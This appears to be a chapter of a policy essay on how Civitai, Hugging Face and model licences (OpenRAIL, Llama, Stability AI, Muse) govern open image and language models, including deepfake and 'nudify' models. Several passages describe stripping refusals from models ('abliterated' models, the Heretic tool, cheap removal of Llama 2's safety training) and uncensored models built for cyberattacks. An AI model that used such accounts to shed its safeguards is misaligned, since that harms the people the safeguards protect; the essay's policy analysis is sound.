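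Defenders of the processors can reply that Stripe has no more duty to process payments for a model that generates sexual images than Stability AI had to supply one. The comparison is reasonable for a single processor but weaker for all of them together. Stability AI's users could go back to Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a site that every processor refuses has no other way to take card payments.

A stronger defence of payment pressure is that it disrupted an abuse that Civitai's own rules had largely failed to stop. The company had banned nonconsensual pornography from the start and real-person bounties since August 2024, yet it still hosted tens of thousands of models of celebrities in spring 2025. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the problem to weak enforcement, since Civitai already had a policy. Civitai acted within days once its chance of regaining card payments depended on removing the models.

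The removal had some effect. Maiberg quotes a prolific maker of nonconsensual images who complained that losing the models "really affect me". More than 100 people joined a group that tried to archive Civitai's files, but one member said many thousands couldn't be saved. Others re-uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Maiberg expected the disruption to be temporary, because the original makers could upload their work elsewhere.

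This defence justifies only one of the payment companies' demands. Civitai could have obeyed the January ultimatum to remove all adult content and still kept every LoRA of an actress whose maker illustrated it with clothed pictures. Of the 323 bounties for real people, 299 had no adult content, so a ban on adult material would have missed most of them. It would also have removed the illustrator's comic. The later demand was better targeted because it covered the models of real people that abusers were downloading, though it also covered Indiana Jones, a fictional character.

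It also protects some victims better than others. Civitai says its moderation includes celebrity-detection software, which can recognise a film star because many labelled photographs of her exist. Maiberg doubts that automated systems can detect a model of someone who isn't well known. If a schoolgirl's classmates uploaded a LoRA of her under an invented name, Civitai would have little way of knowing she was real unless somebody who knew her found it and complained.

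## Hugging Face: what a general model host removes and what it keeps

Civitai, which specialises in image models, banned models of real people in May 2025, and thousands of them soon reappeared on Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts almost every kind of open model, including gpt-oss, Hermes 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and a million applications, according to NVIDIA, the chip company that agreed to buy it in September 2026. Checking every model for ten minutes would take one moderator about 250 years of full-time work, so Hugging Face presumably learns about most bad uploads from other people.

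### Measures short of deletion

Hugging Face has options short of deleting a model. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* sets out several, and the company has also switched off the tool that lets visitors try a model in their browser.

| Measure | What a visitor notices | Who can still get the file |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | A message that the model is "not for all audiences" | Anyone who clicks through |
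| Lower visibility | The model appears less often in lists | Anyone who finds the page |
| Browser tool switched off | No way to try the model on its page | Anyone who can run it elsewhere |
| Access gate | Conditions to accept before downloading | Anyone who meets the conditions |
| Private page | Nothing | The owner and people the owner admits |
| Access disabled | A page with a notice but no download | Only people who already have a copy |

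The label restricts access the least. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, classes it as disclosure rather than access control. Lowering a model's rank can make it hard to find on a site with three million models, and the maker may not notice. How much a gate restricts access depends on its conditions. One that only asks people to tick a box will mainly stop those with little interest in the model.

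### What the policy restricts

Hugging Face made consent a core value when it updated its content policy in 2023. Its announcement, *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), applied consent both to what users see and to how models and data represent people. The current policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026.

The policy bans any sexual content involving minors, whatever its purpose. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* reproduces other restrictions, which cover terrorist content, hate speech, privacy violations, and sexual content made without explicit consent or used for harassment. The policy doesn't otherwise restrict sexual content, so the illustrator in the first section could probably upload a LoRA that draws her invented adults, perhaps with a warning label.

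Several of these rules depend on why someone made something or how they use it. Moderators can apply such rules fairly well to pictures and posts, because they can look at them, but the rules work badly for a LoRA of an actress because, as Civitai had found, a host can't tell what people will do with the file.

One Hugging Face rule comes closer to judging what a model can do. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced in November 2025 that Hugging Face had added this duty after eSafety raised concerns about "nudify" models used against Australian schoolchildren. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing, eSafety can take action against the company.

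ConductAtlas labels the duty as one for Australian users, but eSafety says it applies to all account holders. If the regulator is right, one country's officials changed the terms for everybody who uploads a model. An advocate of user control might dislike that, although the limit concerns child abuse material and the officials are at least answerable to an elected government. It is less clear which steps are appropriate for someone who uploads a general image model. Filtering the training data might count, but that has to happen before the model is trained.

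### Uncensored language models

A model doesn't break Hugging Face's policy just because someone has removed its refusals. The site listed over 6,000 of these "abliterated" models in spring 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, asked how the company applies this rule to models without refusals. In early October it had taken down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. It kept another version by the same maker, also without refusals, that was gated and had a less specific name. It also kept a different maker's model that, according to its page, was built for offensive cybersecurity and has produced working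 ransomware in tests. The company didn't explain the difference when Stokel-Walker asked.

If the name was what mattered in October, a maker can satisfy Hugging Face by choosing a milder one. Judging a model by its advertising still makes some sense, because a title that promises cyberattacks attracts people who want to carry them out, and a moderator can read it without running the model. But the two versions of GLM-5.3 may be equally useful to a criminal, and the security researcher who wanted the first one can't tell from its removal what Hugging Face would accept.

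Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but thought offering everyone models without refusals was a different matter. Heretic has narrowed that difference, because a ready-made download now mainly helps people who don't know that such tools exist or don't want to take the trouble to use them.

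### GPT-4chan

The company faced a similar question in 2022, before it adopted its present policy. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, further trained a publicly available language model on posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. *Automated Trolling*, a University of Pittsburgh case study, describes the board as an incubator for misogyny, racism and encouragement to self-harm. Kilcher called the model GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted on the same board. The bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient, and confused many users before people worked out what was happening.

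Kilcher then published the model on Hugging Face, along with the code to run it but not the bots. Researchers condemned the project. In the discussion on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, one critic wanted a system like those for medical data, where some applicants must pass a course in research ethics before downloading anything. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes another critic, who called Hugging Face the "model custodian" and wanted it to set up an ethics review.

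Kilcher replied that he was using the site only as storage. He challenged a critic to name a concrete harm from access to GPT-4chan that would not be possible with earlier models such as GPT-2, or with "a simple database of swear words". OpenAI later used the same marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss. The argument is stronger for GPT-2 than for the swear words, because a database can't write replies to people. Kilcher had just used his own bots to show what the model could do on a forum, though he could fairly say that he hadn't released the bots.

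Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. But he at first kept GPT-4chan on the site, on two conditions recorded in the AI Incident Database. Its page had to warn clearly about its problems, and the browser tool had to stay off so that the site didn't make the model easier to use. He thought researchers could learn from comparing it with other models. It had scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

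The company soon went further and stopped the downloads. *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan* reproduces the notice that Hugging Face put on the model's page: "Access to this model has been disabled". People had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times according to AI Business, or 1,400 times according to Analytics India Magazine, and they could still use their copies.

Hugging Face still listed the model on Kilcher's profile in 2025. Disabling access to a model, rather than deleting its page, lets outsiders see that the host acted and read what the model was. If the page is completely gone, they can hardly judge whether the host was right to remove it.

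### The models that left Civitai

In July 2025, 404 Media searched for the models that Civitai's users had moved. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from Civitai, gave the reporter a spreadsheet of at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted. It listed each model's name, old address and hash, an exact fingerprint of the file that stays the same when someone renames the file.

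The hashes were useful because the uploaders had disguised the files. On Hugging Face the models had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. The people who had moved the files ran a separate website that showed what each model was and linked to the copy. The reporter entered Wagner and Cetinic's data there and found over 5,000 of the models.

Hugging Face didn't reply to 404 Media. Its policy didn't explicitly ban models of real people, and not all such models were for pornography. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want to mock him. But the great majority depicted female celebrities.

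More than a week later the models were still available. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* also found dozens of models whose file names stated their pornographic purpose, and at least one sexual model with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. These clearly broke the rules on consent and minors. A company spokeswoman asked people to report such content. After Transformer sent the models' addresses, Hugging Face removed only some of them. It had not banned the uploaders by 24 July, although a few accounts had posted much of the collection.

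Civitai's ban made the deleted models much harder for casual users to find. In April 2025 someone could find a model of an actress on Civitai and look at sample pictures before downloading it. By July they had to know that a separate archive existed. Once they knew, it took little extra work, and Transformer's reporter found the material without difficulty. The reporter found copies of at most a tenth of the deleted models on Hugging Face, but that doesn't show how many survived, since other copies were on private computers and perhaps on other sites.

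Lower visibility also hurt the people in the pictures. A woman who suspected that somebody had made a model of her could search for her name on Civitai and ask the site to remove the model, but she is unlikely to recognise herself in a file called "Test model".

Hugging Face could have compared the hashes of its files with those in the spreadsheet to find exact copies without anyone looking at a picture. Uploaders could defeat this by altering each file slightly, which might not have taken them long because they already had software for uploading models in batches. Matching hashes would also have meant adopting Civitai's whole list, including the models of Putin, and so extending the payment companies' ban to a site whose payments nobody had threatened. Hugging Face could instead have used the list to decide which files to inspect first, and then applied its own rule.

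### Tools that run on the site

Kilcher describes Hugging Face as storage, but it also has "Spaces", pages where visitors can use a model in their browser without downloading it. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics audited nearly 500 Spaces that edit images and found signs that 3% checked the pictures they produced. None checked what users typed or uploaded.

The group also created its own Spaces, which it didn't advertise for sexual use, and recorded what visitors asked for. 73% of the requests were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and nearly 7% involved a minor. Senator Margaret Hassan put these findings to Delangue in a letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), adding that seven of nine highly ranked Spaces had digitally undressed a woman in response to a six-word prompt.

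According to the letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but said it couldn't technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. That is plausible for a million applications by different people, which take all kinds of input, but less plausible for the nine near the top of its own rankings. The company can stop individual tools, as it did in 2022 when it switched off GPT-4chan's browser tool while still allowing downloads. Hassan asked for answers by 20 August, and MLex reported that the European Commission was also examining the findings.

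A limit on Spaces would also reduce user control very little, because someone who wants an unrestricted image editor for a lawful purpose can still download one and run it at home.

### How concentrated downloads are

The decisions of a host or developer matter more when most people use that host or that developer's model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses two statistics from economics to measure how unevenly Hugging Face's downloads are spread among countries, developers and models. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the shares, so it depends mostly on the largest ones. The Gini coefficient compares all participants' shares and rises when most participants get very little. The two can give opposite results, as in this invented example of a hub with 1,000 models.

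| How users divide their downloads | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| One model gets 30%, and the other 999 share the rest equally | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| A hundred models share 99% equally, and the other 900 share 1% | 0.01 | 0.89 |

Supporters of user control should worry about both cases. In the first, one developer's filters and refusals come with nearly a third of all downloads. In the second, no developer has that much influence, but a small group that publishes a model with its own values will struggle to reach anyone.

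A developer's download count also depends on who gets credit for fine-tunes. For some analyses, *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits a fine-tune's downloads to the base model's developer. A download of the largest Hermes 4, which Nous Research fine-tuned from a Meta model, would then count for Meta. By that method a hub can look much more concentrated than its long list of fine-tunes suggests. This is partly justified, because all the fine-tunes of one base model inherit the gaps its developer left in the training data.

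Monthly downloads differ widely between models, and gpt-oss-120b has had about 15 times as many as Hermes-4-14B. But download counts are a rough measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that automated programs inflate them, especially for small models, and that a company may download a model once and serve it to many people. Some users also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Still, the report found much the same distribution in other usage data.

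The evidence on sexual video is more direct. *Video Deepfake Abuse* finds that AI sexual video online comes disproportionately from a small number of models, including versions of one called Wan 2.x, and that people get these versions largely from a few sites. This makes enforcement more promising than the number of models suggests, but it also means that people with lawful purposes depend on the same few sites. They are free to go elsewhere, but may find far fewer models there and nobody to help when one doesn't work.

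### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment a year earlier that would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, because the founders wanted to keep the site independent. Delangue now said that the platform needed "more compute, more support, more collaboration, and more visibility". He and the other founders are staying, according to The Next Web (2026).

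Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". In Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, another Nvidia executive argued that the company has an incentive to keep the site neutral, because developers will stay only if they trust it and can run their models anywhere. Nvidia does have an incentive to keep them, since people who download models often buy or rent its chips to run them. But Nvidia also publishes more than 500 of its own models on the site, and it could favour them in the rankings without removing anyone else's.

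The promise covers which companies and chips the site will serve, but not what Hugging Face will do about uncensored models or models of real people. Nvidia might prefer stricter rules, because it has much more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does and depends on governments for permission to sell its chips abroad. It might equally let the founders decide.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has changed little so far. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. American competition officials have asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 model after the announcement, but there is no sign that Nvidia was involved.

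### Whom the host answers to

Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend an account at its discretion. The uploader can complain by email or go to a certified dispute body outside the company. Users get no vote on the rules, and anyone who keeps using the site for ten days after a change is deemed to have accepted it. On paper, this compares well with what AI developers offered in 2023. Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies that year, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

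The site is also more open than a chatbot company about individual disputes. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a model starts a public discussion that anyone can follow, whereas a ChatGPT user can't see what OpenAI refused other people or why. In several of the cases here, though, Hugging Face gave no reasons. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had removed models that imitate Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A rule based on consent wouldn't obviously treat the two men differently.

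An uploader who loses a dispute with Hugging Face still has the model file and can publish it elsewhere, while someone who loses a dispute with OpenAI has no copy of the model. For users, this is the most important difference between the two companies, and it doesn't depend on how well either one behaves.

A woman whose classmates have made an image model of her can complain in a public discussion on Hugging Face, but that draws attention to the file. The alternative is to email the company's safety team. Hugging Face can take down the copy she has found, but not the ones on other people's computers. A closed image service, by contrast, can block her likeness for all its customers at once if it agrees to do so.

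## Acceptable-use licences: OpenRAIL, Llama and Stability AI's 2025 ban on sexual content

Hugging Face's hosting rules have little effect on a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded, but the developer's licence is supposed to apply to that copy too. Developers can use a licence to forbid lawful uses as well as crimes, as Stability AI did in 2025 when it barred people from making sexual content with its models, even on their own computers.

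### How a list of forbidden uses becomes binding

Copyright usually lets the owner of a work stop others from copying it, and a licence is the owner's permission to copy. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, gives that permission with minor conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices. A use-restricted licence also prohibits certain uses of the work.

BigScience, a research collaboration organised by Hugging Face, wrote an early licence of this kind for BLOOM, the language model it released in 2022. BigScience (2022) wanted to promote responsible use as well as open access, and called the licence a Responsible AI License (RAIL). The RAIL Initiative, which helped write it, later adapted it for other models with few changes (*BigScience Open RAIL-M License*). According to *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, a catalogue entry on the OECD's website, the "open" in OpenRAIL means that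 people can use, share and adapt a model without paying, and "responsible" refers to the restrictions.

BigCode, a related project for models that write computer code, makes obeying the restrictions "a condition to the grants" in its licence. Someone who breaks a condition may lose the permission itself, so that any further copying infringes copyright. If the restrictions were ordinary contractual promises, a user who broke them might owe damages, but the developer would usually have to show what it lost.

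The restrictions also have to apply to modified versions of the model. Otherwise anyone could fine-tune it slightly and publish the result without them. The *BigScience RAIL Guide*, a compliance guide by the South Korean phone company SK Telecom, explains that a fine-tuned BLOOM must carry the same restrictions or equivalent ones. One of Stability AI's licences counts both fine-tunes and LoRAs as derivative works. If someone makes a LoRA for a model under that licence and gives it to the illustrator in the first section, the restrictions are supposed to apply to the LoRA too.

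A licence differs from a model card, the description that a developer publishes with a model. Klyman points out that model cards may list unsuitable uses but don't legally bind anyone.

BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors. It has no separate item on weapons, so a person who used BLOOM to design one would breach the licence mainly by breaking the law, but it does require anyone who publishes text from the model to disclose clearly that a machine wrote it. In BigScience's discussion *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that this rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A label would attract the attention that the method is meant to avoid. BigScience presumably intended the rule for spam and propaganda, but it applies to everyone who publishes the model's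 text.

BigScience also wrote in the licence that it "does not aim to impose its values on potential users". Hartford might doubt that, since any list of forbidden uses reflects somebody's values. But the licence doesn't change BLOOM's answers, and the user decides whether to follow the terms. A licence is therefore closer to Hartford's view of responsibility than a trained refusal is, although he never suggested that users should be accountable to the developer.

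### Meta's rules for Llama

Meta puts its rules for Llama in a separate acceptable-use policy, which people accept by using the model. The Llama 3 policy forbids "the solicitation, creation, acquisition, or dissemination of child exploitative content". It also forbids failing to report child sexual abuse material. Users promise not to let anyone else use Llama for the forbidden purposes, so a company that builds a chatbot on Llama promises not to let its customers do so.

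The rules on weapons are broader. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bars uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as activities subject to American laws on biological and chemical weapons. These items fall under a general ban on activities that risk death or injury, which narrows them somewhat, but a nuclear power station would still have reason to ask a lawyer before using Llama to help with its maintenance schedule. The danger of irreversible, large-scale harm hardly justifies restricting that kind of work, though it does justify a limit on bomb design.

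People who share Hartford's views probably find another clause in the Llama 4 policy harder to accept. Users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or turn on anything that Meta has disabled. The policy forbids the modification itself, whatever the reason, so someone who runs Heretic on Llama 4 to get help with a violent novel appears to breach it even before using the modified model.

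The effect of Llama's military clause depends heavily on Meta, which wrote it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used Llama 2 to build a chatbot called ChatBIT. Its makers said it could help with intelligence analysis and command decisions, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. Meta told Reuters that this use violated its terms.

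Three days after that report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Business Standard's *Meta gives US military access to its AI, raising ethical concerns* adds that Meta reportedly made the same exception for similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A company may let some customers do what it forbids to others, and it may have good reasons to favour its own country's forces. But these exceptions made the clause a rule about whose armed forces could use Llama rather than a principled limit on AI in war.

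### Stability AI's ban on lawful sexual content

Stability AI's acceptable-use policy, in effect since 31 July 2025, covers anyone who accesses, uses or distributes the company's technology for business, research or private purposes. It also covers people who reach the models through another company's site.

The policy bans three kinds of material under the heading of sexually explicit content: nonconsensual intimate imagery, illegal pornography, and content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts or sexual violence. Illegal pornography is listed separately, so the ban on content relating to sex must be meant to cover lawful material too. Its limits are unclear. "Relating to" could include a diagram in a sex education leaflet, although the word "explicit" in the heading suggests a narrower ban. The policy doesn't mention nudity, so it might allow the illustrator to draw one of her characters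 getting out of the bath, but not a sex scene.

The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Subject | BLOOM's licence | Meta's Llama policies | Stability AI's 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Bans exploiting or harming minors | Ban child exploitation and failing to report CSAM | Bans CSAM, grooming and "suggestive depictions of minors" |
| Weapons | No separate ban; illegal uses breach the licence | Ban military and nuclear uses, and activities subject to weapons laws | Bans developing or making "illegal or regulated weapons" |
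| Lawful sexual content about adults | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |

Stability AI's weapons clause is also broad, because it could cover a licensed gunsmith's lawful work on regulated weapons. The policy bans "extreme gore" too, which would worry horror illustrators.

The policy doesn't explain the ban on lawful sexual content, and none of the usual grounds for an exception supports it. The illustrator's characters are invented adults, most societies allow at least some sexual content, and no lives are at risk. Mostaque argued in 2022 that a model able to draw both children and sex could combine them. That was a reason to limit what a model can do, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid a particular adult to make sexual images of adults with it. Stability AI may not want to be associated with pornography, which is an ordinary preference for a company but has little to do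 with protecting anyone.

### How the ban took effect on Civitai

Civitai announced its response two days before the policy took effect. According to a copy of the notice, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the company had been looking for solutions "right up to the deadline".

From 30 July, people could no longer use the affected models in Civitai's image generator, even for non-sexual images. These models included Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, several video models and the fast image model SDXL Turbo. Civitai also disabled 563 LoRAs, merges (models made by blending others) and similar files in the generator. It removed every image rated R or higher made with the affected models, fewer than 6,000 in total, and gave uploaders a week to save their copies.

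But Civitai kept the 563 files available for download, so people could still use them on their own computers to make the images that Stability AI had just banned. The policy expressly covers private computers, but in this case it mainly changed what happened on Civitai's servers.

Civitai exempted Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL (a larger model from 2023) and models built on SDXL, so people could still use them to make adult images on the site. The notice doesn't give the reason, but it is probably the older models' licences. As ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* (2022) records, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2 under a version of OpenRAIL dated November 2022, and later used the same licence for SDXL. That licence lists the forbidden uses in its own text. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an earlier licence of the same family.

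Stability AI's newer licence instead refers users to the acceptable-use policy on the company's website, "as may be updated from time to time". The company could therefore add a ban for Stable Diffusion 3.5 by editing a web page, while SDXL's users kept their original list of restrictions. People could go on making adult images on Civitai with SDXL but not with SDXL Turbo, even though Stability AI made Turbo from SDXL and the two models can draw much the same things.

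The change inconvenienced few people. Civitai wrote that the 563 files had "historically seen very limited use", so most of its users who wanted adult images were evidently already using other models. Civitai's ban on models of real people two months earlier had affected far more files.

Civitai also seems to have removed more than it had to. Its R rating covers graphic violence as well as sex, but Stability AI's policy banned gore only if it was "extreme", so Civitai may have removed some violent pictures that the policy allowed. For a site in a hurry, filtering by an existing rating is much easier than checking each picture against another company's policy.

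### Meta's Muse models

By 2026 Meta had replaced Llama with the Muse family of models. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict how a model is used, so people can use Glimmer for military work, nuclear power or erotic fiction as long as they obey the law. They can also modify the model and publish the result under a new name. The user arpecious's *Optime 30B*, for example, carries Meta's description of Glimmer on its download page.

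Baseten, which hosts models, mentions a "usage policy" for Glimmer as well as the licence. If Meta has such a policy, it probably matters more to customers of hosted services than to people who have the weights, because Apache 2.0 already lets those people use the model for anything.

Meta chose different terms for a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which it announced on 15 October 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*. The model has 816 billion parameters, but Meta says it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, so a wealthy hobbyist could run it at home. The weights come under Meta's own Muse Model License, which it describes as having "limited commercial terms".

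The terms for Meta's Muse Spark Open mostly concern hosting companies. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in revenue over the previous 12 months must sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model. Developers may train their own versions or use the model to train smaller ones. Neither Meta's announcement nor the Financial Express article describes any forbidden content, but those rules may be in a separate document, as they were for Llama.

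Moonshot set the same figure for Kimi K3 in July. Its condition applies to companies that give customers "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Companies that build the model into a particular feature of another product are exempt. The condition is presumably meant to protect Moonshot's income, but it could also affect user control. Most people use Kimi K3 through a host, and the large hosts that give them the most control are the ones that need Moonshot's agreement. Moonshot could ask those hosts to enforce usage rules in return, although there is no sign that it has.

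Meta relies on training as well as the licence. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training after pretraining because of the particular risks of open weights. Meta says the results show strong safeguards in the categories it measured, and that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. It invites developers to fine-tune the model, but doesn't say in the announcement how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning. If the extra training mainly taught the model to refuse, people can probably remove its effect, as they have with other open models.

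Meta has not released the weights of its most advanced model, Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as reasons for generally not publishing the company's best technology. Meta could have published Wonder under a very strict licence if it thought that would prevent serious misuse. It may also have wanted to keep a commercial advantage, but its choice suggests that it doesn't rely on licences to control the models that worry it most.

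### Can a restricted model be open?

The RAIL Initiative considers a model open if people can get it free of charge, adapt it and pass it on, even if its licence prohibits a list of harmful uses. Its paper *From RAIL to Open RAIL* acknowledges that the restrictions on BLOOM and its derivatives are a "meaningful difference" from the usual way of licensing software.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the standard definition of open-source software, under which a licence can't stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. In 2024 it published a separate standard for AI, under which people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, change and share it. Business Standard reports that Llama doesn't meet this standard because of its forbidden uses, its commercial limits and Meta's secrecy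 about the training data.

OSI's rule only keeps a developer from adding its own prohibitions to the licence. It doesn't mean that OSI wants to allow child abuse material. Making such material with Glimmer is the same crime as making it with Llama, because a licence can't give anyone permission to break the law.

A practical argument for the rule is that restrictions accumulate when a product uses several models. Suppose a small company builds a product from five models, each with a list of 15 forbidden uses. The company has to read 75 clauses, some of which will forbid nearly the same thing in different words, and pass them all on to its customers. If a developer can change its list, the company also has to keep checking it. An advocate of user control might add that the developer has no special insight into what the company should do.

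Another objection to such clauses is that they either repeat the law, which adds little, or go beyond it, which puts the developer's judgement in place of the legislature's. BLOOM's ban on harming minors mostly repeats existing law, while Stability AI's ban on sexual content clearly goes beyond the law in many countries.

The argument is good but incomplete, since countries have different laws and some have no clear rule on AI-generated abuse images. A licence can set the same minimum everywhere. It may also give the developer grounds to ask a hub to take down a fine-tune without waiting for a prosecutor. These benefits apply to the exceptions that nearly everyone accepts, but they don't justify a ban on the illustrator's comic.

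Part of the dispute is over terminology. ScanCode LicenseDB classifies both BLOOM's licence and Meta's policy for Llama 4 as "Proprietary Free", meaning that the terms require no payment but aren't open source. A supporter of OpenRAIL could accept that label without conceding anything substantive, because "open-weight" describes BLOOM well enough.

TechCentral.ie notes that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. A developer that adds even a sensible list of forbidden uses may therefore face more paperwork than one that adds none, which is an odd incentive if regulators also want developers to discourage misuse.

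### Enforcement

Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, published in November 2024, argues that Llama's use restrictions matter little because Meta can't take the model away from anyone who breaks them. It cites a study in which removing Llama 2's safety training cost $200. It also points to dark-web hacking tools that ran on altered versions of the same model despite the policy.

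Transformer's reporter asked Meta how it enforced its terms and how often. Meta didn't reply, and the reporter found no public case in which it had enforced them. In the closest case, ChatBIT, Meta told Reuters that it had taken action against the developers but didn't say what it had done, so outsiders can't judge whether it had any effect. Meta also called a single outdated version of Llama "irrelevant" to China's military ambitions. That may be true, but the remark suggests that Meta didn't expect its licence to prevent military use.

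To enforce its licence against a private user, a developer would have to learn what the person was doing on their own machine, identify them, and show that they had accepted the terms. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, revoking permission to copy them achieves little, and the developer can rely only on the contract, which may not bind someone who got the file from a friend.

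No developer appears to have publicly taken a private user to court for breaking the rules in one of these lists. Some may have sent private warnings, but those can't discourage users who don't know about them.

### Companies obey more than individuals do

Defenders of these licences can reply that they were always aimed mainly at companies rather than people at home. Companies have lawyers, assets and reputations, and most would rather comply than test a doubtful clause in court. SK Telecom's guide supports this, as it tells developers to pass on BLOOM's restrictions and companies that offer a service to take measures against misuse by their customers.

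Civitai's response to Stability AI is better evidence, because Civitai changed its behaviour. It plainly disliked the new policy and promised to keep advocating for "creative freedom", but it removed the images before the deadline, without any public sign of a lawsuit. Civitai also ran the affected models on its own machines, so the licence applied to it directly as a user.

Hosting companies are easy for a developer to find. Meta named seven that were offering Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, including Baseten, Groq and Together AI. If one of them ignored the licence, Meta could notice by looking at the company's website. Terms that bind only these hosts can still affect a large share of the model's users.

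But ChatBIT is a problem for this defence, because its makers were identifiable university researchers who published a paper on it, and Meta's terms still didn't deter them. Institutions obey a licence when the developer or a court can penalise them, or when they value the developer's goodwill. A foreign military laboratory may have no reason to care about either.

A licence can have its greatest effect where the case for a limit is weakest, because the companies that obey licences are mostly ones that would obey the law anyway. Stability AI's clause on child abuse material made no visible difference to Civitai, which had already banned such material. The weapons clauses probably made no visible difference either, since the companies that obey them weren't going to make nerve gas. The policy's only visible effect on Civitai came from its ban on sexual content, much of which was presumably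 lawful.

The clauses on children and weapons still have uses. A hub that wants to remove a nudifying LoRA can cite the base model's licence as well as its own rules, and a nervous employee can cite the licence to refuse a manager's bad request. But anyone who defends a restrictive licence as protection against dangerous people needs better evidence than compliance by harmless users.

### Accepting terms that a developer can change

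Advocates of user control can accept some licence terms without contradiction. Nobody has to download Stable Diffusion 3.5, and keeping an agreement is one way to exercise autonomy. Hartford's argument from ownership is also weaker than it appears. He owns the computer, but if the licence is valid, he only has permission to use the weights, much as owning a record player wouldn't give him the right to sell copies of the records.

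Terms that the developer can rewrite are harder to accept. A person who downloaded Stable Diffusion 3.5 in early 2025 to draw an adult comic could read the policy of the time and decide whether to agree. By August the policy prohibited the comic, although the model on the person's computer had not changed. If their earlier agreement also covers the new ban, they agreed to a rule that did not yet exist.

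It is fair to tell someone who has spent an afternoon with a model to switch to another, but less fair to tell a fine-tune maker who has spent months building on it, or an artist halfway through a series whose characters have to look the same on every page. A developer can wait until people depend on a model and then change the terms. That risk exists even if Stability AI did not plan to do this.

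Letting developers update their lists of prohibited uses has advantages. A developer can't recall an open model, so changing the terms is one of its few ways to respond to a new kind of abuse. Someone who wrote a list in 2022 might not have thought of websites that generate fake nude images of schoolgirls. Developers can also use updates to remove restrictions, as Meta did for the American military. A permanent list would preserve mistakes such as BigScience's disclosure rule, which caught the steganography researcher.

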